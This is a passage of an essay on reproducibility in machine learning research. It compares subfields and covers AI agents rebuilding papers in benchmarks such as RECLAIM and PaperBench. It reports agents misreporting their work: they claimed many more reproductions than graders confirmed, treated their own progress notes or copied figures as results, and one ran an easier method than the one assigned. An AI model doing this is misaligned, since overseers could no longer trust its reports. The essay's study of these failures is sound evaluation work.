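More detailed papers would help with many of these decisions, if authors know they are making them. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey of 900 people in which 84% were unaware or unsure that how an experiment is implemented can cause variation. Even a complete paper would not fix other problems, such as a poorly tuned baseline.

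### Other explanations

Raff cautions that the reader's expertise could account for some of the differences, but nobody has yet had specialists from each subfield try to reproduce the same papers.

Page limits may well make papers worse, but they probably explain little of the difference between subfields, because conferences in all three have them. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that page limits push implementation details out of the paper and into the code, which makes increasingly complex models hard to reimplement. Raff found that the least readable papers, which were also the hardest to reproduce, were on average three to six pages shorter than the others. But neither the number of pages nor the presence of an appendix was significantly related to successful reproduction.

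The age of an area doesn't explain much either, at least in Raff's data. Deep learning is newer than kernel methods or linear models, yet Raff had much more success reproducing deep learning papers. Age may help indirectly by giving people time to write good libraries, but a popular new area can get them quickly.

Industry secrecy has no clear effect on what published papers report. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with and without industry authors on each item, at each conference and in each year. Industry papers did better in 200 of 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, which is consistent with chance. Secrecy could still affect which work companies publish. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be similar to academic research. If companies don't publish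 their work on training large language models, the published papers will make language research look easier to reproduce than it is.

These explanations overlap and are hard to separate. When Raff tested features one at a time, stated hyperparameters and computing needs were both strongly related to success. In the follow-up, Raff put 23 features into one model of how long a rebuild took, and readability remained significant but hyperparameters and computing needs did not. This could mean that authors who write clearly also tend to state their hyperparameters, and that clear writing matters more. But if missing hyperparameters force someone to reread a paper, they also lower its readability score, so including readability in the model would hide their effect.

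The existing comparisons each hold only a few things constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raff's 255 papers | The reader | One person chose the papers and knew some topics better than others |
| The study with the 40-hour limit | Time limit and method of choosing papers | Very few papers in each subfield |
| Coakley and colleagues | Conferences, questions and the model that read the papers | Measures reporting, with no rebuilding |
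| Salunkhe and colleagues | AI agents and their instructions | Groups papers by what authors released, not by subfield |
| Bouthillier and colleagues | Number of runs for each source of noise | No reinforcement learning and no rebuilding from text |

### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would match papers from reinforcement learning, vision and language by year, length, type of author, computing needs and the size of the claimed gain relative to the variation between random seeds. To measure that variation, the organizers would have to run each paper's original code with new seeds, so they could only include papers with working code. The people trying to reproduce the results would not see that code.

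Three people would separately try to reproduce each paper, including at least one specialist in its subfield and at least one person from another subfield. Each would get 40 hours and the same computing power. In half of the attempts, chosen at random, they would also get a list of choices missing from the paper, which someone else had compiled from the code. If the list removed most of the difference between subfields, omissions would be the main cause of that difference. If specialists did much better than the others without the list but not with it, their advantage would probably come from guessing the defaults.

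Results from Ma and colleagues give some reason to expect the list to help. When they supplied the missing information, the share of method descriptions rated ready to implement rose from 14% to 98%. But a description rated ready to implement won't necessarily lead to the published score, so the study would need complete rebuilds.

The organizers could then use variance component analysis, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* describes, to estimate how much of the total variation comes from each source, including the subfield, the paper, the person and the seed.

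Such a study would take a lot of work. Attempts at the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so three attempts at one paper give less information than single attempts at three papers. If attempts at the same paper have a correlation of 0.5, three attempts at each of 54 papers in a subfield give about as much information as 81 independent attempts, which is roughly enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. Three subfields would require 486 attempts and up to 19,440 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. Measuring the effect of the list within each subfield would require even more attempts.

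Matching papers on noise also makes the reinforcement learning sample unrepresentative, because few reinforcement learning papers have as little noise as an ImageNet paper. The study might therefore find no difference between subfields even if ordinary reinforcement learning papers are much harder to rebuild. Measuring that difference would require a second, random sample from each subfield.

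## How well do AI agents rebuild papers, and does it depend on the subject?

AI agents could make large comparisons of subfields affordable. One person might need ten years for a study with 486 attempts. In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues paid an average of $12.21 per attempt, so 486 attempts at that price would cost about $6,000. An agent can also try hundreds of papers under the same rules without getting tired or more practised, but it may know some subjects better than others because its training data covered them better.

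An agent can fail to rebuild a paper because the agent is weak rather than because the paper is poor. The agents in RECLAIM mostly failed on recent papers without public code, and there is very little evidence on whether the subject made a difference.

### Rerunning is much easier than rebuilding

Agents are already good at rerunning code that works. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results people had already reproduced, so it doesn't measure how well agents handle other papers.

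PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch, without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the grading rubrics, which divide each replication into a hierarchy of smaller requirements. For a paper about a new loss function, a rubric might give some credit for writing the loss correctly, some for training the model and some for getting similar results. An agent can therefore earn a fairly good score without reproducing the paper's main result, so a PaperBench score is not a success rate like Raff's 63.5%.

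PaperBench is also too small to compare subjects. If its 20 papers were split evenly between reinforcement learning, vision and language, each subject would have six or seven, so one unusually hard paper could change its average considerably.

### Four agents and 100 papers

RECLAIM has 34 papers with public code, data and weights, 33 with code and data but no weights, and 33 with data but no code. For each paper, the agent gets the text, the supplementary files, links to whatever the authors released, and the result to reproduce. It has to work out from the paper which settings produced that result. It can use up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, depending on the size of the experiment.

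Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each paper. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, used the logs and output files from each attempt to grade it from 0 to 10. A score of at least 8 counted as a reproduction.

| Agent | Code, data and weights | Code and data | Data only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
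| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

Only the last column measures rebuilding. Muse Spark's 15% has a Wilson interval of 7% to 31%, so the true rate could be twice as high. The 15% figure is far below Raff's rate, but not below that of Gundersen's team, which had one full success in 15 (about 7%) with its 40-hour limit.

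Across all four agents, missing weights made almost no difference to the success rate, while missing code more than halved it. Some of that fall may come from the size of the experiments. Papers without code needed an estimated 19 hours of computing on average, compared with four for papers with the full set of artefacts, and agents did worse on bigger experiments. They rarely ran out of computing time, though. In 48 attempts at the 12 papers with the largest time allowance, they succeeded once and used 6% of the time available. Eight of those papers had no code, and none had the full set of artefacts.

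These rates don't show what the strongest models can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also gave the agents only simple tools and no instructions tailored to each model. A stronger model, or the same model with better instructions, might do much better.

### What went wrong without code

A language model read the record of each attempt and labelled the main reason it failed. The table shows the 132 attempts at papers without code. Some of its numbers are the totals minus the counts for the other two groups of papers.

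| Outcome | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper | 38 |
| Ran a different experiment from the one required | 24 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 15 |
| Reproduced the result | 13 |
| Measured the wrong model, data set, split or scale | 11 |
| Never started the experiment | 10 |
| Other failures, or no label | 21 |

The most common mistake was moving on to a paper's new method without first matching its reported score for an older one. This was easy to avoid, because papers usually report both scores, so an agent can rebuild the older method first and compare. In the successful attempts that involved rebuilding, agents made checks like this before they used much computing time. When MiniMax-M2.7 tried to rebuild a vision paper on recognizing rare categories, its version of the older method scored 54.2% instead of 61.4%.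 It continued anyway, and its version of the new method reached 40.8%, far short of the paper's 65.9%.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made another kind of mistake on a paper about how language models work internally. It was supposed to test one method but chose another because the other was the "cleanest to implement". These two kinds of mistake accounted for 12 to 18 of each agent's 33 attempts, and the stronger agents were not clearly better at avoiding them. But over all 100 papers, the two strongest agents left their work unchecked 20 times and the two weakest 43 times.

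Missing code seems to matter mainly because it makes it harder for agents to run the right experiment. Without code, they ran it in 28 of 132 attempts, and 13 of those 28 (46%) got the right result. When agents had code and data, 29 of the 66 attempts that ran the right experiment (44%) got the right result, and when they also had weights, 31 of 55 did (56%). Agents probably ran the right experiment mostly on the easier papers, so these figures don't prove that the text was sufficient for the others. But they suggest that agents could improve a lot without any improvement in the papers.

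### Did the subject matter?

RECLAIM's published data include each paper's metric but not its subject. Judging by the metrics, about eight of the 33 papers without code are about images, video or 3D shapes. About three measure how well an agent or robot performs a task, and at least two are about language models. Many of the others either have a metric that could belong to almost any subject, such as "test accuracy", or deal with other problems, such as predicting drug interactions.

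Salunkhe and colleagues have released the record of every attempt, so someone could sort the results by subject, but that wouldn't settle much. The 13 successes without code may involve as few as five papers, because several agents may have reproduced the same ones. With three reinforcement learning papers, a single paper could change the success rate from 0% to 33%.

Simulators did cause trouble in at least one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to rebuild a robotics paper with incompatible versions of two simulation packages, MuJoCo and robosuite, a mistake a person could easily have made. The mismatch produced no error message but corrupted the training data, so the recorded actions no longer reproduced the expert's movements. The agent discovered this only after training on the data, and spent the rest of the attempt on the problem.

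RECLAIM's tolerance would also make a comparison between subjects misleading. Of the 33 targets for papers without code, 18 are single numbers. The agent has to come within the tolerance that the authors state or, if they state none, within 5% of the published number. Suppose an agent rebuilds a method perfectly and runs it once. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and the authors published an average of n runs, the difference between the new score and the published one has a standard deviation of

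s × √(1 + 1/n)

The table applies this to four experiments from earlier sections, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Experiment | s as a share of the average score | Chance that a perfect rebuild lands within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| TRPO on Hopper | about 4% | about 70% |
| R1-Distill on AIME'24 | 17% | about 22% |
| PPO on HalfCheetah | about 43% | about 9% |

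An agent could therefore pass much more often on image classifiers than on PPO agents, even if it rebuilt both equally well. As in the MNIST example, the rule is also lenient for high accuracies, and an agent can pass with 92.5% if the paper reports 97.3%. A fair comparison would base each paper's tolerance on the variation between seeds, or let the agent average several runs.

### Tests of a single subject

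Agents can do far better when the papers suit them. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave a coding agent the text of four papers and any data supplied with or cited in them, but barred it from using the original code. Two of the papers, both from 2017, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn from both data and a known physical equation. The third was about finding the equations that govern a system's motion from measurements, and the fourth was about combining physical laws with noisy observations. In twelve attempts, the agent matched all 158 of the results it set out to reproduce.

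This is not a 100% success rate in RECLAIM's sense, because the agent itself chose which results to reproduce and how to judge each one. An attempt could finish only when every result on its list had passed, so it is more informative that all twelve attempts finished. Attempts at the same paper also differed in their lists of results and in how closely their numbers matched the published ones.

These papers were probably easier than most of RECLAIM's. Much of their data comes from equations that a reader can solve on a computer, so there is less to download and less data that can differ from the original. At least three of the four are also well known and old enough that the model could have seen many versions of their code during training, and a ban on opening the authors' code doesn't prevent that.

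The instructions probably helped as well. Hans and Bilionis found that agents given a simple prompt often stopped after reproducing part of a paper or treated their own progress reports as evidence. They sometimes counted figures copied from the paper as results. So the researchers made the agent keep a file listing each result with the run that produced it and a comparison with the paper. A result counted only after it passed checks outside the agent. A routine like this directly targets the most common mistake in RECLAIM, so it would be worth trying on the same 100 papers.

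In SciReplicate-Bench, agents write algorithms described in language papers, and in LMR-Bench they fill in missing parts of the code from language modelling research. Filling in missing code is easier than a full rebuild, because the remaining code contains many of the details that a paper leaves out. A good score on either test therefore wouldn't show that language papers are easier to rebuild than vision papers. To compare the two subjects, researchers would have to remove similar amounts of the code that accompanies papers in each.

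Other work focuses on producing code rather than results. *Paper2Code* presents PaperCoder, a system in which several agents work together to plan a program, analyse what each part should do and write it. A complete and sensible-looking program helps someone rebuilding a paper, but it isn't enough, as RECLAIM's 38 unchecked rebuilds show.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

The largest collection of attempts comes from an event in July and August 2026, organized by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv. Volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce ICML 2026 papers and published a logbook for each attempt. Abid counts 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 2,226 papers in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

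| Result | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% (242 papers) |

These groups overlap. They also mix reruns with rebuilds, because the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* allowed agents to use the authors' code where it existed and required them to attempt an independent reproduction where it didn't. The 12% is therefore not a success rate for rebuilding from the paper alone, and the totals aren't broken down by topic.

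Verifying one claim could be much easier than reproducing a paper. The agents were supposed to run a substantial experiment where possible and to label a smaller test as "toy", but they had limited resources. The first 750 eligible participants who asked received $20 each in computing credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). That credit would buy ten hours on an H100 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed.

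Some tests had little to do with the paper being reproduced. One entry in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena, covers a paper on a new way for language models to process long texts. The agent gave an existing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten mathematics problems instead of building the method, and reported that the model solved three, though the entry does class this as toy-scale.

Other entries needed no experiment. *Falsification logbook* rejects six claims from a paper on reasoning in language models by checking them against the paper's own tables and figures. For example, the paper claims a 45% drop on one test, but its numbers give a drop of 26 percentage points, or 35%. The correction is useful, but it doesn't show whether the experiment can be reproduced.

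The overall number of small tests is unclear, but only 46 of the top two entrants' 3,883 claims were labelled "toy", according to a commenter who recounted the event's public records in reply to a post by the runner-up, ProCreations. These entrants had good reason to avoid the label, because a toy test earned one point and a verified or falsified claim earned two. Each also submitted more than 350 logbooks, or about 19 a day, which leaves little time for careful work on any one paper.

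The same recount found 405 claims that one team had verified and another had falsified. One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values including its endpoint. One agent tested the endpoint, where the statement failed. Another tested values inside the range, where it held, and attributed a failure near the endpoint to slow convergence. A single model, GLM-5.2, judged both logbooks and accepted both conclusions because each fitted the evidence in its own logbook. A verdict from this event therefore describes how well one attempt supported its conclusion, and a person or a better test is needed to decide between two attempts.

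Sorting the verdicts by topic wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because participants chose their own papers, as in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

A separate check of ICML 2026 avoided that problem by taking all 168 papers selected for talks. SAI, which a University of Chicago computer scientist co-founded, used agents to run the papers' code. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Another article, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five claims an agent could check. Either way, agents confirmed more than 40% of the claims in only about a third of the papers, even though most of the papers had public code.

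SAI put the typical cost of completely reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and for 17 papers the cost was over $100,000. RECLAIM's attempts could cost $12 only because Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. A larger study could do the same, but it would test only a small part of each paper.

### When is a failure the paper's fault?

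Researchers often can't tell whether the agent or the paper caused a failure. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same computers, so they could not separate the agents' mistakes from ordinary variation between runs or machines. The computers caused some failures. Five times, MiniMax-M2.7 got stuck on a paper with complete artefacts because a software package had no ready-made version for the computer's type of processor.

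Failed reruns often require no changes from the authors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but judged that 68 of those failures required no action from the authors, for instance because an experiment was too long to run during a review or used private data. The authors had explained such limits in a checklist, which a reader with only the paper would not have.

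Agents can also wrongly conclude that a paper is incorrect. Dong and colleagues describe a case from the Hugging Face event in which the organizers withdrew one such verdict because it was based on a comparison of running times in different units.

In other cases the fault lies with the authors' materials. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 87 papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper, mostly missing code or differences between the code and the text. Researchers who checked 120 of these findings judged only 1.7% incorrect and another 8% trivial.

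RECLAIM includes two clear examples of bugs that a reader would have avoided by writing the program from the paper's text. In one, the original training program ignored a setting that the paper gave as 0.9 and used 0.5 instead. Muse Spark 1.2 fixed the program and got an average precision of 98.90%, compared with 98.89% in the paper. In the other, the code in the repository for a method called LayerNorm Scaling converted the method's name to lower case and then compared it with "LNS" in capitals, so it never applied the method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed this by comparing the repository with an older version of the code in the paper's supplement.

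### How reliable are the graders?

The LayerNorm Scaling attempt also shows that a result can pass without really supporting the paper. The score was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version | Paper | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the method | 26.73 | 25.07 |
| With the method | 25.76 | 24.93 |
| Improvement | 0.97 | 0.14 |

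The agent's 24.93 is within 5% of the target, so the grader counted the paper as reproduced. But the method's advantage shrank by about 85%, which the grader attributed to the use of a single seed. That may be right, but the result still leaves doubt about whether the method works.

Graders are still needed because agents judge their own work poorly. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

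To test the grader, people who had not seen its scores graded all 396 attempts that had started. Their verdicts and the grader's had an F1 of 0.82, where 1 means that both approved exactly the same attempts. If the people approved 73 attempts, as the grader did, the two agreed on about 60 and each approved about 13 that the other rejected. Errors of that size may cancel out in the overall success rate. They matter more for the 13 successes without code, and could easily be larger than a difference between subjects with a few papers each.

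All four agents in RECLAIM are newer than the papers, so their training data may also include the authors' code. This would help most with papers whose code is public, so RECLAIM could overstate how much access to the code helps. In tests that withhold public code, such as PaperBench, an agent may reproduce code from its training data that it isn't allowed to open. This risk is lower for papers whose authors never released any code. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that anyone can rebuild it each year from new papers, which would help if the papers are newer than the models.

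RECLAIM also compares papers that have code with different papers that don't, so it can't fully isolate the effect of the code. Researchers could take new papers with working code from each subject and have the same agent attempt each one several times, half the time with the code and half without. If the agent usually succeeded with the code and failed without it, the likely causes would be gaps in the text or the agent's trouble following the text. A third set of attempts with a list of missing details, as in the study proposed for human readers, would help separate these causes.

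## Could one reproduction method serve every subfield?

Any general method for reproducing AI papers, whether people or AI agents follow it, must extract the claim to test, fill in what the paper omits, run the experiment, and judge whether the result matches. Every subfield needs these four steps, but each needs its own rules for carrying them out.

| Step | Reinforcement learning | Vision | Tests of language models | Human evaluation |
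| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the claim | Average reward on a named task | Accuracy or FID on a benchmark | Share of questions answered correctly | Which system raters prefer |
| Fill in omissions | Base code, initial weights, scaling | Training recipe, resizing, pretrained weights | Prompt, token settings, answer extraction | Raters' question and training |
| Run | Many seeds, same simulator version | A few seeds, same images | Repeated runs, same model version | New raters, same texts |
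| Judge | Compare two sets of runs | Tolerance around one score | Tolerance around an average | Agreement between groups of raters |

Missing details are much harder to fill in for some subfields than for others. A reader can try three resizing functions in an afternoon and see which one gives the paper's score for an older model, but can't use trial and error to recover the question that researchers asked raters.

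### One description for every study

Snelleman and colleagues propose a common format for the first step. They represent a study as a graph that links hypotheses to experiments. Each experiment applies a method to data and produces outcomes. An analysis turns the outcomes into results, and the interpretation is what those results mean for the hypothesis. One experiment can test several hypotheses, and one interpretation can draw on several experiments.

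In the MNIST example, the hypothesis is that the convolutional network beats the dense one, the outcomes are the predicted labels, and the results are the two error rates. The interpretation is that the difference is significant. The first reader's rebuild did not uphold that interpretation. An agent's score would be the share of the graph it can uphold, so researchers could compare scores across papers without the separate rubric that PaperBench uses for each one.

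To test the format, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro fill it in for 20 papers and asked each paper's first author to correct its output. The model was good at identifying how a study fits together, and the authors corrected none of the links between interpretations and hypotheses. But they corrected the metrics in 47% of the experiments, and 70% of the individual results were wrong or missing. In a quarter of the papers, the model missed at least one hypothesis or experiment. It was also much worse at reading plots than tables, which could be a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where papers often present their main results as learning curves.

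The sample is a weak basis for the team's conclusion that the format works across a wide range of subfields. Twelve of the 20 papers share an author with the study, and the team had already used two of them to improve the prompt. Judging by their titles, four of the papers are about reinforcement learning and one is about language models. Many of the others are about choosing or tuning algorithms, and none is clearly an ordinary vision paper. The study also didn't test whether the graphs help anyone reproduce a paper.

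*ARA* (2026) takes a similar approach, using agents to reconstruct a study's workflow from the document alone and then rate its reproducibility. The ratings agreed with people's about 60% of the time, and on one set of papers they were almost a full grade too high on average. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) describes a narrower system that fills in a checklist for a single subfield, the study of algorithms that imitate natural selection. Its answers matched people's 77% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the narrower system could also read the authors' code and had different questions to answer. Still, the result suggests trying a specialized checklist before assuming that a general description is good enough.

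### Three ways to judge a match

Salunkhe and colleagues needed several kinds of target even for a single conference. Of the 100 targets in RECLAIM, 62 are single numbers, 21 are baselines the method must beat, and 14 are thresholds it must reach.

A fixed percentage is the simplest tolerance for single numbers, but it can be far too loose or too strict, as two of the benchmark's papers show. One reports a validation accuracy of 94.57% ± 0.33. A 5% tolerance would be 4.7 points, 14 times the reported spread, so a rebuild with 90% accuracy would pass. Another, from the set used to develop the benchmark, reports an average score per episode of 138.0 ± 88.1. A 5% tolerance would be 6.9 points, about a thirteenth of the spread, so even a perfect rebuild would usually fail if it were run once. RECLAIM uses the paper's own tolerance where one is stated, which is better. But unless the paper explains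 its "±", the figure could be a standard deviation or a standard error, and with five runs the standard error is less than half the standard deviation.

When scores vary this much, it makes more sense to compare two sets of runs. However, accepting the rebuild whenever a statistical test finds no significant difference would make noisier experiments easier to reproduce, because the test would miss larger differences. PPO's scores on HalfCheetah have a standard deviation of about 1,300 points, so with five runs of each version, a difference must reach about 1,900 points to be significant. If the original averaged 3,000, a rebuild that averaged 1,500 would pass.

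An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, d, and accepts the rebuild only if the 90% interval for the true difference lies entirely between −d and d. If the two versions are equally good and their scores have standard deviation s, then for an 80% chance of passing, each version needs about

n = 17 × (s/d)²

runs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with s = 0.10 and d = 0.2 points, that is about five runs, or slightly more after correcting for the small sample. For PPO on HalfCheetah, with d = 600 points (20% of the average), it is about 80. The original also needs 80 runs, and a reader who has only the paper can't add any. For many reinforcement learning papers, the verdict would have to be "inconclusive".

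Human evaluation needs a different comparison, because the question is whether two groups of people would judge the same texts in the same way. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two groups each judge 100 translations, each group calls 90 of them acceptable, and their verdicts agree on 86. That sounds high, but two groups labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

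κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For larger groups of raters, Belz's QRA++ scheme uses statistics related to this one. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) lists them as Fleiss's kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if there are several labels. To compare findings, the scheme checks whether pairs of systems keep the same order. This check is the closest thing to a universal criterion, since it works for rewards, accuracies and human ratings. But it is crude, because a paper that compares two systems has only one pair, and a worthless rebuild would get that pair's order right half the time.

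### The mix of papers sets the headline score

A benchmark's overall score also depends on which papers are in it. RECLAIM has almost equal numbers of papers with all artefacts, with code but no weights, and with no code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41%, 27% and 12% of these groups, or 27 of the 100 papers. But at NeurIPS 2025, Salunkhe and colleagues found the three groups in the proportions 33, 44 and 13. Weighting the rates accordingly gives

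(33 × 41% + 44 × 27% + 13 × 12%) / (33 + 44 + 13) ≈ 30%

The three-point change is smaller than the standard error, which is about five points. Other mixes of papers could have a larger effect, and could even change which agent comes first. Muse Spark 1.2 scores 23% on the whole benchmark and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 27%. On the NeurIPS mix, they score 25% and 30%. If the benchmark had only papers without code, Muse Spark would lead with 15% to DeepSeek's 12%, a difference of a single paper.

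Nobody has published comparable reproduction rates by subfield, so the following example is invented. Method A was tuned on vision papers and method B on a broader collection.

| | Vision | Language | Reinforcement learning | Average if 80% of papers are vision, 10% each of the others | Average with equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 70% | 50% | 20% | 63% | 47% |
| Method B | 55% | 50% | 40% | 53% | 48% |

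On a benchmark made up mostly of vision papers, method A scores ten points higher than method B. Someone who chose A for that reason would succeed half as often on reinforcement learning papers as they would with B. A benchmark with an equal mix of subfields also hides this difference, because the two methods' averages are nearly the same. A benchmark meant to be general should therefore report results for each subfield separately.

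RECLAIM's 5% tolerance would distort such rates further. Suppose a method correctly rebuilt 60% of papers in both vision and reinforcement learning. It would score about 60% on vision experiments as stable as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only about 5% on reinforcement learning experiments as noisy as PPO on HalfCheetah.

### One checklist or several?

Any reproduction method would have fewer gaps to fill if papers omitted less. Conferences have mostly used checklists to encourage fuller reporting. AAAI, for example, uses one checklist for all subfields. It has 13 questions about computational experiments, on details such as the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware and the final hyperparameters. It has no questions about prompts, simulator versions or human raters. Snelleman and colleagues, who include their completed checklist in their paper, answered "NA" to the question about final hyperparameters,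 although their results depend heavily on a prompt and a temperature setting. They report both, but the checklist didn't lead them to do so.

ACL Rolling Review screens submissions to the main language conferences with the Responsible NLP checklist, which is divided into modules. All authors answer questions about limitations and risks. The other modules cover the use or creation of artefacts, computational experiments, human annotators or participants, and AI assistants. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), a justified "no" isn't grounds for rejection, but a misleading answer can be.

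The modules depend on what the researchers did, which seems better than sorting papers by subfield because a paper can belong to more than one. For example, if a team trains a language model with reinforcement learning and asks people to rate its answers, its paper needs the questions for language, reinforcement learning and human raters.

The existing modules still have gaps. The one on human annotators calls for the full instructions, which anyone repeating the evaluation needs, but most of its other questions are about ethics, such as consent and fair pay, and none covers how many people rated each text. The module on experiments calls for the settings of evaluation software but not the full prompt given to a language model. A reinforcement learning module could include questions on the simulator and task versions, the codebase and exact revision, the score of every run, and whether scores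 come from the end of training or its best point. A vision module could include questions on resizing, pretrained weights and steps added at test time.

More questions also mean more work for authors, and the general checklists had little visible effect except on hardware reporting. A conference could test whether a new module helps by giving it to a random half of the relevant authors and comparing the two groups' papers.

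### Checking the logs instead

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences can make papers reproducible and propose that reviewers verify some of the evidence instead. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, including the training settings, the loss over time and the final scores, and reviewers would check that the logs match the paper. In a second stage, authors would also submit the model's saved outputs and the evaluation code, and reviewers would recompute the scores. Each paper would then get a public rating for consistency.

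Reviewing only the evaluation script is much less work than reviewing all the code. When five experienced reviewers tried it, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 to 60. Reviewers already rarely look at code. Of the 74 submissions the team handled as area chairs at recent vision conferences, 16 came with code, and only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned it.

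The proposal would work better in some subfields than in others. For an image classifier, recomputing the accuracy from thousands of saved predictions is a meaningful check. For a language model, rescoring the saved outputs would catch errors in extracting and scoring the answers. But in reinforcement learning, the saved output may be just a list of rewards, and averaging them again doesn't show that the agent earned them. Saving the agent's actions would be better, because a reviewer could replay them in the same simulator if it is deterministic. The proposal doesn't cover human studies or experiments with physical robots.

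The team acknowledges that authors can also forge logs and outputs. The recomputed score will also be wrong if the model was trained on the test data. Still, the logs could help with rebuilding as well as verification if conferences publish them, as the team wants. A log that records every training setting would supply many of the details missing from the paper.

### Should the paper be enough?

These remedies reflect a disagreement about what a paper is for. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argue that work others can rerun but not rebuild is "at best, ineffective science", because nobody really understands why it works. They think conferences shouldn't require code, because authors who release it can leave details out of the paper, and reviewers may be satisfied that the program runs without checking that it does what the paper describes. Without released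 code, other researchers must rebuild the method before they can use it, which tests the paper's description.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied the method using the released code or direct translations of that code, and for six years nobody publicly documented that the code and the paper describe different steps. Raff and Farris believe that without the code, failed attempts to reproduce the method would have pushed its authors to correct the paper sooner.

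That is possible, but the example also supports releasing code, because nobody could have found the mismatch without it. The authors might also have ignored pressure, since nearly half of Raff's emails to authors went unanswered. Raff and Farris admit that they have no comparable evidence that withholding code helps and aren't sure how to design a good experiment to test this.

Others treat the code as the real record of an experiment. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey focused on high performance computing, states that reproducibility is impossible without shared code and data. The claim about code is too strong for machine learning, because Raff rebuilt 162 papers without looking at the original code. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) makes a more careful case, describing code as an objective catalogue of every implementation detail,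 which a reader can consult to learn why a rebuild failed. But it also values new programs written from the article, because they are unlikely to repeat the original's bugs.

Drummond (2009) argues in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* that both sides care too much about repeating experiments. In the 1670s, the astronomer Ole Rømer inferred from eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io that light travels at a finite speed. Many scientists preferred other explanations until 1729, when James Bradley reached the same conclusion from a different effect, small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Repeating Rømer's observations would not have settled the matter. Drummond concludes that researchers should "replicate the result not the experiment", and that exact repetition does little except detect fraud, which he considers too rare to justify the effort.

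Drummond is right that a different experiment can provide stronger evidence when it succeeds, but a failure is hard to interpret. If a method wins on one simulated robot and loses on another, the original result could be wrong, or it could be correct but limited to the first robot. Readers would often face this problem in reinforcement learning, because Henderson and colleagues found that rankings change from robot to robot. Exact repetition also catches honest mistakes, such as the bug in the LayerNorm Scaling repository.

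These positions can be combined, at least for papers with public code. A researcher could first rebuild the result from the text and record the score, then read the code to explain any difference, and finally test the claim on a new task or data set. The order matters because someone who has already read the code can no longer test whether the paper alone was enough.
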